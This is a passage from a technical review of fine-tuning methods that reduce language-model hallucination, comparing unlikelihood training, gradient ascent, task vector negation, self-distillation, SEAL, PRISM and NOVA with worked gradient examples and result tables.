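Unlikelihood training has a drawback when the labels are imprecise. Suppose an annotator marks "the 1905 Nobel Prize" as a single false span, and the model gives "Prize" a probability of 0.98 after "Nobel". Gradient ascent lowers the logit of "Prize" with a gradient of only 0.02, whereas unlikelihood uses a gradient of 0.98, even though the word is correct. Training on correct text elsewhere in the dataset then has to restore its probability. Penalizing $p$ itself, instead of its logarithm, gives a gradient of $p(1-p)$, which is small for both very probable and very improbable tokens, but this also makes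 it slow to correct an error the model is confident in.

### Where the removed probability goes

The probability removed from "1905" goes to other tokens, but neither penalty has a term for the correct year. Both raise the other logits in proportion to the probabilities those tokens already have, so the most probable of them gets the largest boost. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves this for a closely related penalty in reinforcement learning.

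In the table, the model's second choice happened to be right. Suppose instead that the model gives "1905" 90%, "1904" 6% and the true year, "1903", 2%. One unlikelihood step of the same size lowers "1905" to 71% and raises "1904" to 20%, but raises "1903" to only 4.7%. "1904" is now more than four times as likely as "1903", up from three times. With enough training, the model would stop writing 1905 and start writing 1904.

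Penalizing one token can even lower the probability of other tokens that were already unlikely. In the third row of the table, gradient ascent took less than one percentage point from "1905", yet "1903" gained almost six. The rest came from the thousands of unmarked tokens, whose combined probability fell from 9% to about 4%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is worse when the penalized token is already unlikely. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the effect appears even in multiclass logistic regression, so it comes from the softmax rather than from language itself. Unlikelihood loss largely avoids it because it pushes only weakly on improbable tokens.

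### A test on 111,897 summaries

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2025) is the fullest direct comparison of these penalties for reducing hallucination, though it measures faithfulness rather than factuality. Four open models (Llama-3.2-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) summarized news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and chat conversations from SAMSum. The researchers used real model output because they considered planted errors unrealistic.

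GPT-4o then read each summary beside its source, wrote out its reasoning, and listed the spans that the source did not support. Summaries with no unsupported spans became positive examples and the rest became negative ones, giving a training set of 64,219 positives and 47,678 negatives. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was by far the least reliable. On SAMSum, GPT-4o found unsupported text in 83% of its summaries, compared with 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In those flawed summaries, an average of 43% of tokens were hallucinated for the 1B model and 23% for the 8B model. Both shares are much higher than in the financial answers that Li, Guo and colleagues studied.

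The first two methods combine ordinary training on positive summaries with a penalty on the marked tokens of negative ones. A weight $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. For unlikelihood, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -(1-\epsilon)\displaystyle\sum_{t} \log p_t & \text{for a faithful summary,}\\[2ex] -\epsilon \displaystyle\sum_{t \in H} \log(1-p_t) & \text{for an unfaithful one,}\end{cases}$$

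where $p_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$ and $H$ is the set of hallucinated positions. Gradient ascent replaces the second line with $+\epsilon\sum_{t\in H}\log p_t$. The sound words of an unfaithful summary appear in neither formula, so the model is not punished for them but doesn't learn from them either.

The third method, task vector negation, works on finished weights. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Huang and colleagues obtained one vector from training on faithful summaries and another from training on unfaithful ones, then added the first to the original weights and subtracted the second:

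$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}.$$

The idea comes from earlier work that made a model less toxic by training a copy on toxic text and subtracting what the copy had learned. Here both copies learn to summarize, and the subtraction should mostly cancel that shared part and leave the difference in faithfulness. If $c$ is the shared part, its weight in the result is $(1-\epsilon)-\epsilon = 1-2\epsilon$, which is 0.4 at $\epsilon = 0.3$, zero at 0.5 and negative beyond that. The formula for the negative vector doesn't single out the marked spans, so it is unclear how much of the method's effect comes from span-level labels rather than labels on whole summaries.

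All models trained for one epoch with LoRA at a rank of 128. The baseline was SFT on the faithful summaries alone, which is what a developer would get by simply filtering out the bad ones. The test set had 2,819 documents. The main score was G-Eval, for which GPT-4o grades a summary's consistency with its source on a scale up to 5, supplemented by AlignScore and BARTScore. Higher is better on all three, including the negative BARTScore values. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SAMSum:

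| Training | Weight $\epsilon$ | G-Eval | AlignScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on faithful summaries only | – | 4.581 | 0.900 | −3.143 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 4.641 | 0.918 | −3.158 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.5 | 4.749 | 0.918 | −3.198 |
| Task vector negation | 0.3 | 4.760 | 0.928 | −3.213 |

Task vector negation does slightly better here, but unlikelihood was more reliable. Unlikelihood beat the baseline on both G-Eval and AlignScore for all four models on all three collections. Averaged over those twelve combinations, G-Eval rose by 0.16 with unlikelihood, 0.07 with task vector negation and 0.03 with gradient ascent. Task vector negation lowered Llama-3.2-1B's G-Eval score on all three collections, by as much as 0.13 on XSum, and gradient ascent lowered it slightly on XSum. These results, from the paper's tables, contradict the statement in its text that every method improved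 every model.

In one SAMSum conversation, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday party, and Robert tells her to text him the shop's address. The baseline model wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address of the store", which reverses the roles. After gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he had asked for it. The task vector model got the detail about the address right but wrote that Pam had asked for help with shopping, cooking and cleaning, which she had planned to do herself.

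### Why gradient ascent needed a weight near 0.01

Gradient ascent helped only at a very small weight, about 0.01. At larger weights the summaries got worse, until the model could no longer write coherent text. Unlikelihood still gave consistent gains at a weight of 0.7, and task vector negation tolerated moderate values. Huang and colleagues suspect that a method's tolerance for larger weights determines how much it can learn from negative examples, but they don't derive this from the losses.

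The forces calculated above suggest a reason. Suppose a well-predicted word in a faithful summary has a probability of 0.98, and training has already reduced a marked token's probability to 0.001. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, cross-entropy pushes the faithful word up with a force of 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, while gradient ascent pushes the marked token down with a force of 0.5 × 0.999, or about 0.5. The push on a token the model has practically stopped writing is therefore about fifty times as strong as the push on the faithful word. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the force is about 0.01 on the marked token and 0.02 on the faithful word, so gradient ascent no longer outweighs cross-entropy. Unlikelihood at $\epsilon = 0.5$ pushes the same marked token down with a force of only 0.0005.

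The mix of training data probably made the problem worse. The training set pooled summaries from all four models, and about 85% of the negative ones came from models other than Llama-3.1-8B. The 8B model must rarely have assigned high probability to many of their marked tokens, and gradient ascent makes its largest updates on such low-probability tokens. Unlikelihood training has little effect on them and acts mainly on errors that the model being trained is likely to make. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring the probabilities of the marked tokens, but it fits the pattern well.

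### How far the results can be trusted

Nobody systematically checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgment, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of the spans it marked is an open question. GPT-4o also produced the G-Eval scores, so those scores may repeat the labels' mistakes. AlignScore is a separate system and agrees with G-Eval on unlikelihood training, so the whole gain is probably not an artefact of the grader. But neither score measures how much of the source a summary covers, so part of the improvement may come from summaries that leave things out.

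BARTScore, which uses a separate language model, BART, to calculate how probable one text is given another, gives the opposite result in many cases. For the model in the table, it fell with every method, and it fell most with the one that scored highest on G-Eval and AlignScore. Huang and colleagues suspect that training which lowers token probabilities also lowers BARTScore, and they draw no conclusions from it. Their explanation isn't entirely convincing, because BARTScore is calculated from the finished summary with BART's probabilities, not those of the trained model, and it rose under unlikelihood training in nine of the twelve combinations. It fell most consistently under task vector negation, which has no loss term that lowers probabilities. It is also somewhat unclear what BARTScore measured here. Huang and colleagues describe it as the probability of the source given the summary,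 whereas the original *BARTScore* paper (2021) measures faithfulness as the probability of the summary given the source.

A larger gap is the lack of a DPO baseline. Without one, developers can't tell from the study whether marking spans is worth the effort, since a simple preference between two whole summaries might work as well. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) includes both DPO and unlikelihood, but mainly as baselines for a different method, which beat them on average over 11 summarization datasets.

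### A penalty supplies no correct word

Penalizing false words suits summarization because the right answer is in the prompt. A model that has learned not to write that Robert provided the address can still draw on the conversation, which shows that he asked for it. When a model answers a question from memory, the penalty improves accuracy only if the answer it gives instead is correct.

Penalties alone can work well if the model's other candidates are good. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong solutions to mathematical problems and never rewarded a right one. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, slightly more than the 74.1% it reached when trained only on correct solutions. They penalized every token of a wrong solution, using $p$ rather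 than its logarithm. They attribute the success to knowledge the model already had. Before training, it solved 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so the probability taken from wrong solutions could usually shift to correct ones. Penalties help less with a date that the model never learned, because removing one wrong year leaves it to guess another.

The replacement need not even be a sensible word. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, penalized the hallucinated spans in a small model's own summaries of news articles and trained normally on the other tokens. An automatic check had found hallucinations in 21.3% of the summaries. Both penalties reduced that to between 3% and 4%, but both also introduced obvious defects:

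| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Repeated words | Stray double question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3% | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1% | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted negative training | 3.7% | 99 | 67 |

Without normal training on the unmarked tokens, the model produced only disfluent text after a few steps. Replacing a marked token with a pair of question marks reduces the penalty as much as replacing it with the correct name, because the penalty depends only on the probability of the marked token.

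Targeted negative training, the method in the last row, trains the model towards the original model's distribution with the marked token's probability set to zero and the rest scaled up to sum to one. Unlikelihood pushes towards a similar target, but one based on the current model. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) defines an unlearning loss that deletes the unwanted token from the current model's distribution and trains towards what remains, and this loss has the same gradient as unlikelihood. Because the current model's distribution shifts during training, errors can build up. Targeted negative training uses the original model's distribution, which stays fixed, and this helps with fluency. In a further test on a larger model, it also kept the summaries closer to the originals for reductions in hallucination of up to 50%, but reducing hallucination further was difficult.

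A fixed target still contains no new facts. If the original model gives "1905" a probability of 90%, "1904" 6% and "1903" 2%, deleting "1905" and rescaling the rest leaves "1904" at 60% and "1903" at 20%. Welleck and colleagues did not have this problem in their basic method because they raised the probability of the true next word at the same position where they penalized a repeated one. Zhang and colleagues point out that doing the same for false statements would require a correction for every marked token. The October 2025 dataset has no such corrections, so it also could not support a contrastive comparison between a false span and its true counterpart.

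## Training answers that go beyond what the model knows

The penalties above act on words that someone has marked as false, but SFT can make a model less accurate even when every training answer is true. Suppose the training data gives the capital of a province that the model knows nothing about. SFT teaches the model the right name, but the model then tends to do worse on other questions, including some that it used to get right.

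Much later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned a model on short questions that it had to answer from memory, and varied the share of facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many new facts it had learned. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Accuracy could also fall on unrelated kinds of questions. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could worsen answers about who founded a company. The researchers interpreted this as the model learning to give answers it had no knowledge to support.

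Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer open models and explained the result differently. They argue that the model mostly forgets, because new facts overwrite old ones about similar things.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Both studies sort facts with a procedure called SLiCK, which asks the untuned model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues used 20 prompts per question, each with three examples. A fact is "highly known" if the model answers correctly every time and "unknown" if it never does. Facts in between are "maybe known" or "weakly known". Of 3,530 questions in a development set, 46.6% were highly known and 15.8% unknown.

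The main experiment used 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. The known facts teach the model only the question-and-answer format. Accuracy on a separate set of highly known facts, which were not used in training, measures how much the model has forgotten. A hallucination in this study is therefore a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. This is a failure of factuality because the prompt contains no document.

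With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the held-out facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the format. It then fell to 78% while the model was learning the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model only half knew. On these "maybe known" facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped from about 64% to 43%.

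### Why new facts displace old ones

There were three possible explanations: the model might learn a habit of guessing, as the 2024 study proposed; it might run out of room to store facts; or new facts might interfere with stored facts about similar things. To distinguish between these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. For both groups, the question, countries and training were the same, and the model learned all the invented facts.

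If guessing were the cause, both kinds of name should do equal harm, and if storage were the cause, harm should grow with the number of facts whatever the names. Neither happened. With a million invented places, the name-like ones cost the model 39 points on real places it had known, and the random identifiers cost at most 4. Two intermediate kinds of name, with one or two tokens replaced by pieces of random identifiers, filled in the gap. These are the results for 10,000 invented places, with similarity measured inside the model before any fine-tuning:

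| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Treat each subject as a vector $k$ and each answer as a vector $u$, and suppose that the network stores all its facts as pairs of these in a single matrix. One training step on a new subject with answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

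$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle \, \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets stand for inner products. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. An identifier pushes towards "Greece" just as hard, but its overlap with Milan is small. The model forgets Milan when the accumulated pushes exceed the lead that "Italy" had over its nearest rival. This would also explain why half-known facts suffer more, since their lead is smaller to begin with.

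The experiment is good evidence for interference, but it does not fully rule out the habit explanation, because a habit of guessing could depend on how closely a question resembles the training data. A model that has learned to guess about Bergadena might also guess about Milan, while one that has learned to guess about strings of random characters probably would not. The test set also contains only facts that the model once knew, so it cannot show whether the model has become more likely to guess about things it never knew. Other work provides evidence of that. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which fine-tuned models, asked about something unknown, imitated the answers that had accompanied unknown examples in training. *SEAT* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, a model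 that had admitted ignorance gave confident, made-up answers instead, even about matters unrelated to the training data. Both mechanisms are probably at work, but interference is the better-tested explanation for why a model loses facts.

### Self-distillation and its rivals

If the new facts are unwanted, the simplest remedy is to stop the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and froze the rest of the network. The small model learned the format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93.1% of the old ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave nearly the same result as standard SFT. In the larger models, training only the attention layers was not enough, and the researchers had to restrict training to just one of the attention weight matrices.

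Self-distillation is for cases where the model should learn the new facts too. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on known facts, then froze a copy as the "teacher". Training continued on all the facts with an extra term that keeps the model's predictions close to the teacher's. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(q_t \,\|\, p_t\right),$$

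where $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the teacher's and the model's distributions over the next token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1.

A model can learn a new answer while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know it. At a single position, with $\lambda = 1$, this loss is lowest when the model's distribution is the average of the teacher's and one that puts all its probability on the training answer. Suppose the teacher, asked about Bergadena, gives Italy 50%, Spain 20% and Greece 5%, and the training answer is Greece. The loss is then lowest when the model gives Greece 52.5%, Italy 25% and Spain 10%. The model's top answer is now correct, but Italy remains a plausible alternative. Standard SFT would keep pushing Greece towards 100% and Italy towards zero, and by the formula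 above, part of that change would carry over to Milan.

The table compares self-distillation with methods that restrain the weights instead of the predictions, each at its best setting, on the small model.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
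| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for known facts. A stronger version kept 86.9% of the old facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. LoRA, which experiments in this field usually use, evidently doesn't protect old facts very well by itself.

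Further tests suggest that the benefit comes from preserving the teacher's most probable alternatives. In the experiment with 10,000 invented places, matching only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as matching the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points. Matching 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, the same as standard SFT. Self-distillation also shifted the model's internal representations of known places less, by 5% compared with about 11% under standard SFT on name-like places. The shift for random identifiers was also 5%.

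The evidence from ordinary instruction data is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model, and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. The untuned model scored 82.0%. Standard SFT ended at 79.5%, a loss of only about six questions, while self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. After three of the five epochs, standard SFT had reached 86.9%, higher than the final score of either of the other two methods. A developer who stopped there would have had no forgetting to repair, and the 2024 study gives much the same advice. Self-distillation had the highest rate of preferred answers on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, at 52.3% against 50.5% for standard SFT, but repeated runs of the same model differ by a point or two.

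### Leaving doubtful words out of the loss

Self-distillation treats all tokens of the training answer alike. An older method excludes doubtful tokens from training. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) ran a detector over the reference summaries in a news dataset and removed from the loss the words it flagged as unsupported by the article. The resulting model's summaries were more faithful than those of a model trained on every word, according to both the detector and human annotators.

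If the training data contains a false sentence about Curie, masking the loss on "1905" keeps that sentence from training the model to produce the year. But the model still reads "1905" when it predicts the words that follow, so it learns to continue from the false year unless the mask also covers a later phrase such as "for work on cathode rays".

Without a detector, a developer can drop the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) found that starting this partway through training made summaries more faithful without making them copy more from the article. The method assumes that unsupported words have a higher loss than supported ones. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found this to be true for most of the datasets it examined. In one collection of medical texts, the average loss was 2.4 for unsupported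 names and between 0.5 and 0.6 for supported ones. But on XSum, it was 1.9 for unsupported names and up to 2.6 for supported ones.

### SEAL gives the model a way to decline a target

Masking removes the training signal from a doubtful word. SEAL, which Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, introduced, uses the word to teach the model about the limits of its knowledge. It adds a "rejection token" to the vocabulary. Whenever the model's top prediction differs from the training answer, SEAL moves part of the target from the given token to the rejection token. The share it moves is

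$$\alpha_t = c\left(1 - \frac{p(y_t)}{\max_w p(w)}\right),$$

where $y_t$ is the given token, the denominator is the probability of the model's favourite, and $c$ is a cap of 0.5. With $R$ for the rejection token, the loss at that position becomes

$$-(1-\alpha_t)\log p(y_t) - \alpha_t \log p(R).$$

A further term penalizes the rejection token wherever the model predicts the given token correctly, so that it does not learn to reject everything.

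Suppose the training answer has the true year, "1903", but the model gives it 5% and gives "1905" 80%. SEAL moves about 47% of the target to the rejection token, so the model learns to assign some probability to rejection at this point. This also cuts the upward push on the logit of "1903" from 0.95 to 0.48, so SEAL corrects a real error more slowly. SEAL also reacts to differences unrelated to knowledge. If the model gives "tea" a slightly higher probability where the training answer has "coffee", part of the target still goes to rejection. If the training answer has a false year that the model already favours, $\alpha_t$ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

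At this cap, SEAL also delays the learning of an unfamiliar fact rather than preventing it. The given token always keeps at least half of the target probability, so with enough repetition it becomes the model's most likely token, and $\alpha_t$ then falls to zero. The method's effect therefore probably depends on stopping training early enough. Huang and colleagues trained for three epochs.

The trained model never outputs the rejection token when it writes, but the software keeps eight candidate texts and lowers the scores of those in which the token was probable. The token's probability seems to indicate whether the model knows an answer. In a test on 500 questions, half of them known to the model, the token had a probability below 0.1 for 75.2% of the known questions and was among the top three predictions for 77.8% of the unknown ones. Ordinary confidence is less useful after fine-tuning.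 *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two instruction-tuned models gave with at least 95% confidence, and only about 74% were correct. Discarding the least confident fifth raised accuracy by just three to five points, because instruction tuning had made the models almost equally confident in right and wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues trained three models on questions and answers generated from Wikipedia, and tested factuality on six datasets. SEAL beat standard SFT on all six with every model. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B:

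| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | PopQA accuracy | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.0% | 33.2% | 33.1 | 29.3 |
| Standard SFT | 64.1% | 32.3% | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| SEAL | 66.5% | 39.0% | 29.8 | 17.7 |

SEAL recovers only part of what models lose in fine-tuning. Across the three models and six datasets, the untuned model still had a better main score than SEAL in 13 of 18 cases. Biographies lose an especially large number of correct claims, and SEAL recovers only a quarter of that loss. Training accounts for about half of SEAL's FActScore improvement over SFT, and the rest comes from how it generates text. With the ordinary word-by-word generation that the baselines used, SEAL's FActScore was 27.4.

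### PRISM penalizes facts that are somewhat doubtful

SEAL infers uncertainty from the model's own predictions, while PRISM gets it from labels on the training data and combines those labels with an unlikelihood penalty like the one described earlier. Xu and colleagues applied PRISM to 265,568 real user prompts with answers written by DeepSeek-V3. They extracted about 3.3 million atomic facts from the answers and 867,202 links, each showing that a fact relies on another part of the answer or on the prompt.

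These annotations are converted into numbers for each token in two steps. First, a fact mask marks the tokens that belong to a factual claim, such as names, figures and their predicates, and the penalty can apply only to these tokens. Second, each sentence gets a risk score between 0 and 1, which is raised to match the highest score among the sentences it directly relies on if that score is higher. The support weight $w$ of each token is one minus its sentence's final risk score.

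Suppose an answer first states that Curie shared the 1905 prize, then that she won it two years after her doctorate. The first sentence has a risk of 0.6 and the second a risk of 0.1. Because the second relies on the first, its risk rises to 0.6 and its support weight falls to 0.4. The formula passes risk along only one link. For a third sentence that relies only on the second, it would use the second's original risk of 0.1, so it could miss an error two steps down the chain.

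Two gates then determine whether the penalty applies to a token in the fact mask. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the token in the training answer, and $q$ its probability for the most likely alternative token.

1. The training token must be the model's current favourite.
2. It must remain the favourite if its probability falls from $p$ to $pw$ and the other tokens share what it loses in proportion to their probabilities.

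If both gates are open, the penalty is $-(1-w)\log(1-p)$. PRISM averages the penalty over all tokens in the fact mask, multiplies the average by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the ordinary SFT loss.

Oddly, the second gate can leave a more doubtful fact uncorrected while penalizing a less doubtful one. Suppose a token has probability $p = 0.8$ and its rival has $q = 0.1$. At a support weight of 0.5, the token's probability would fall to 0.4. The other tokens would together rise from 0.2 to 0.6, so the rival would triple to 0.3. The token would still be more probable than its rival, so the penalty applies. At a support weight of 0.3, which marks a more doubtful fact, the token would fall to 0.24 and the rival would rise to 0.38. The rival would then have the higher probability, so PRISM switches the penalty off, and standard SFT keeps making the token more probable.

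Rearranging the condition shows where the limit lies. The second gate is open only when

$$w \ge \frac{q}{p\,(1-p+q)}.$$

In the example, this requires a support weight of at least 0.42, or a risk of at most 0.58. A risk of 1 makes $w$ zero, so the gate can never open, and a risk of 0 gives the penalty no weight even if the gate opens. PRISM therefore depends entirely on scores in between, and would reduce to standard SFT if each sentence were labeled only true or false.

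The limit is also tightest when the model has a good alternative. If the model gives "1905" a probability of 60% and the correct "1903" 35%, the penalty applies only when the risk is below about 0.22. A penalty would be most useful here, because most of the probability it removed would go to the correct year. Xu and colleagues added the gate so that the penalty would never push the model towards a continuation other than the one in the training answer. That is sensible if the training answer is probably right, but much less so if it is probably wrong.

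Where the penalty does apply, it limits confidence more than it removes the fact. The SFT term raises the token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, and unlikelihood lowers it in proportion to $p$. The two balance at

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\,(1-w)\,N/N_{\text{fact}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $N_{\text{fact}}$ the number in the fact mask. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.5$ and a fifth of the tokens in the mask, the balance is at 0.8. Training would leave the model about 80% sure of a doubtful year instead of almost certain, and it would normally still write it.

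### What PRISM gained, and at what cost

On three base models, Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with standard SFT, SEAL and NOVA, which filters the training data. Each cell gives the average of three hallucination tests, followed by the average of four tests of general ability: broad knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
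| Standard SFT | 74.0 / 75.4 | 73.0 / 73.9 | 71.5 / 47.3 |
| SEAL | 73.0 / 76.1 | 75.0 / 77.2 | 71.4 / 47.0 |
| NOVA | 74.4 / 74.1 | 74.9 / 77.8 | 67.2 / 49.1 |
| PRISM | 74.5 / 77.1 | 75.7 / 77.8 | 72.9 / 48.0 |

PRISM has the best average hallucination score on every model, 0.1 to 1.4 points above the next best. Its general averages are no lower than those of standard SFT, but some individual scores are. On Qwen3-8B, the rise in the average comes almost entirely from instruction following, where standard SFT did unusually badly (45.7 against 61.9), while the mathematics score fell from 88.0 to 85.7. On Llama-3.1-8B, broad knowledge and instruction following both fell by about three points.

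The hallucination tests mostly measure faithfulness to supplied text. For PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, the model received five retrieved passages with each question. The third test checks whether a supplied text supports the answer. A model could improve on all three by using the supplied text more accurately, without any change in its answers from memory. The tests therefore don't match PRISM's purpose, which is to make the model less confident about facts it can't support.

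The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the penalty counts. Xu and colleagues varied it on Qwen3-4B:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Hallucination tests | General ability | Broad knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard SFT) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.01 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 53.4 |
| 0.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 51.8 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 54.5 |

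Xu and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which a stronger penalty improves factuality but lowers general ability. Weights of 0.5 and 1.0 do lower general ability, by 1.5 to 2 points compared with standard SFT and by more than 3 compared with a weight of 0.1. The improvement in factuality is much less clear, because the hallucination average barely changes and does not rise steadily. A weight of 0.01, which should hardly differ from standard SFT, lowers both averages and reduces the instruction-following score by seven points. This suggests chance differences between runs are about as large as the effects, and they report no repeated runs. The main comparison also uses the weight that did best on these same tests, 0.1, which makes PRISM look somewhat better than it is.

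Removing the fact mask left the hallucination average almost unchanged at 74.3 but lowered general ability from 77.1 to 73.0, mainly in instruction following. Restricting the penalty to factual words therefore seems to protect other skills. Removing the model-aware reallocation instead gave averages of 73.8 for hallucination and 75.0 for general ability, both slightly below standard SFT.

### Filtering out unfamiliar examples

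The alternative to changing the loss is to leave unfamiliar examples out of the training set. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced NOVA, which does this for general instruction data, where there is no list of separate facts to sort into known and unknown. NOVA samples several answers to each training prompt from the untuned model and computes two scores. The first measures how widely the answers scatter in the model's internal representation. For the second, NOVA groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the share that fall in the group matching the training answer. If eight of ten answers date Curie's physics prize to 1903, a training answer with "1903" gets 0.8 on the second score.

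An example counts as familiar if the scatter is small and the share is large. This measures agreement with the model rather than truth, so a false answer that the model also tends to give passes easily. NOVA then averages each example's familiarity rank with its quality rank, as scored by a separate reward model, and keeps the top 5% to 15%.

Si and colleagues compared training Llama-3-8B on all 52,002 Alpaca examples with training it on the top 5% by this ranking. Training on the smaller set raised the FActScore of biographies from 42.4 to 50.3. The number of facts per biography rose slightly, from 17.1 to 17.9, so the model did not gain accuracy by saying less. Faithfulness to supplied documents improved by about five points. But three other filters, which ignore familiarity and select for qualities such as difficulty or diversity, reached about 48 with the same amount of data. Most of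 the gain may therefore come from training on much less data, which also gives the model less time to learn new facts.

An ablation on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 gives a stronger reason to think that familiarity matters, and also shows its price:

| Selection of the top 5% | FActScore | MT-Bench (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all data) | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
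| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Training only on familiar examples produced by far the most accurate biographies, but it made the model much worse at following instructions. The most familiar examples are probably also the simplest, and the model learns little from them about handling complicated requests.

NOVA's results did not fully carry over to Xu and colleagues' comparison, which used a different reward model to judge quality. NOVA helped slightly on the two Qwen models but did worse than standard SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered the hallucination average by more than four points. Kaplan and colleagues found another drawback to training only on familiar material. The untuned small model got "weakly known" facts right about 15% of the time. Its accuracy on them fell to 4% or 5% after training on highly known facts only, but stayed near 14% when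 the training set included unknown facts.

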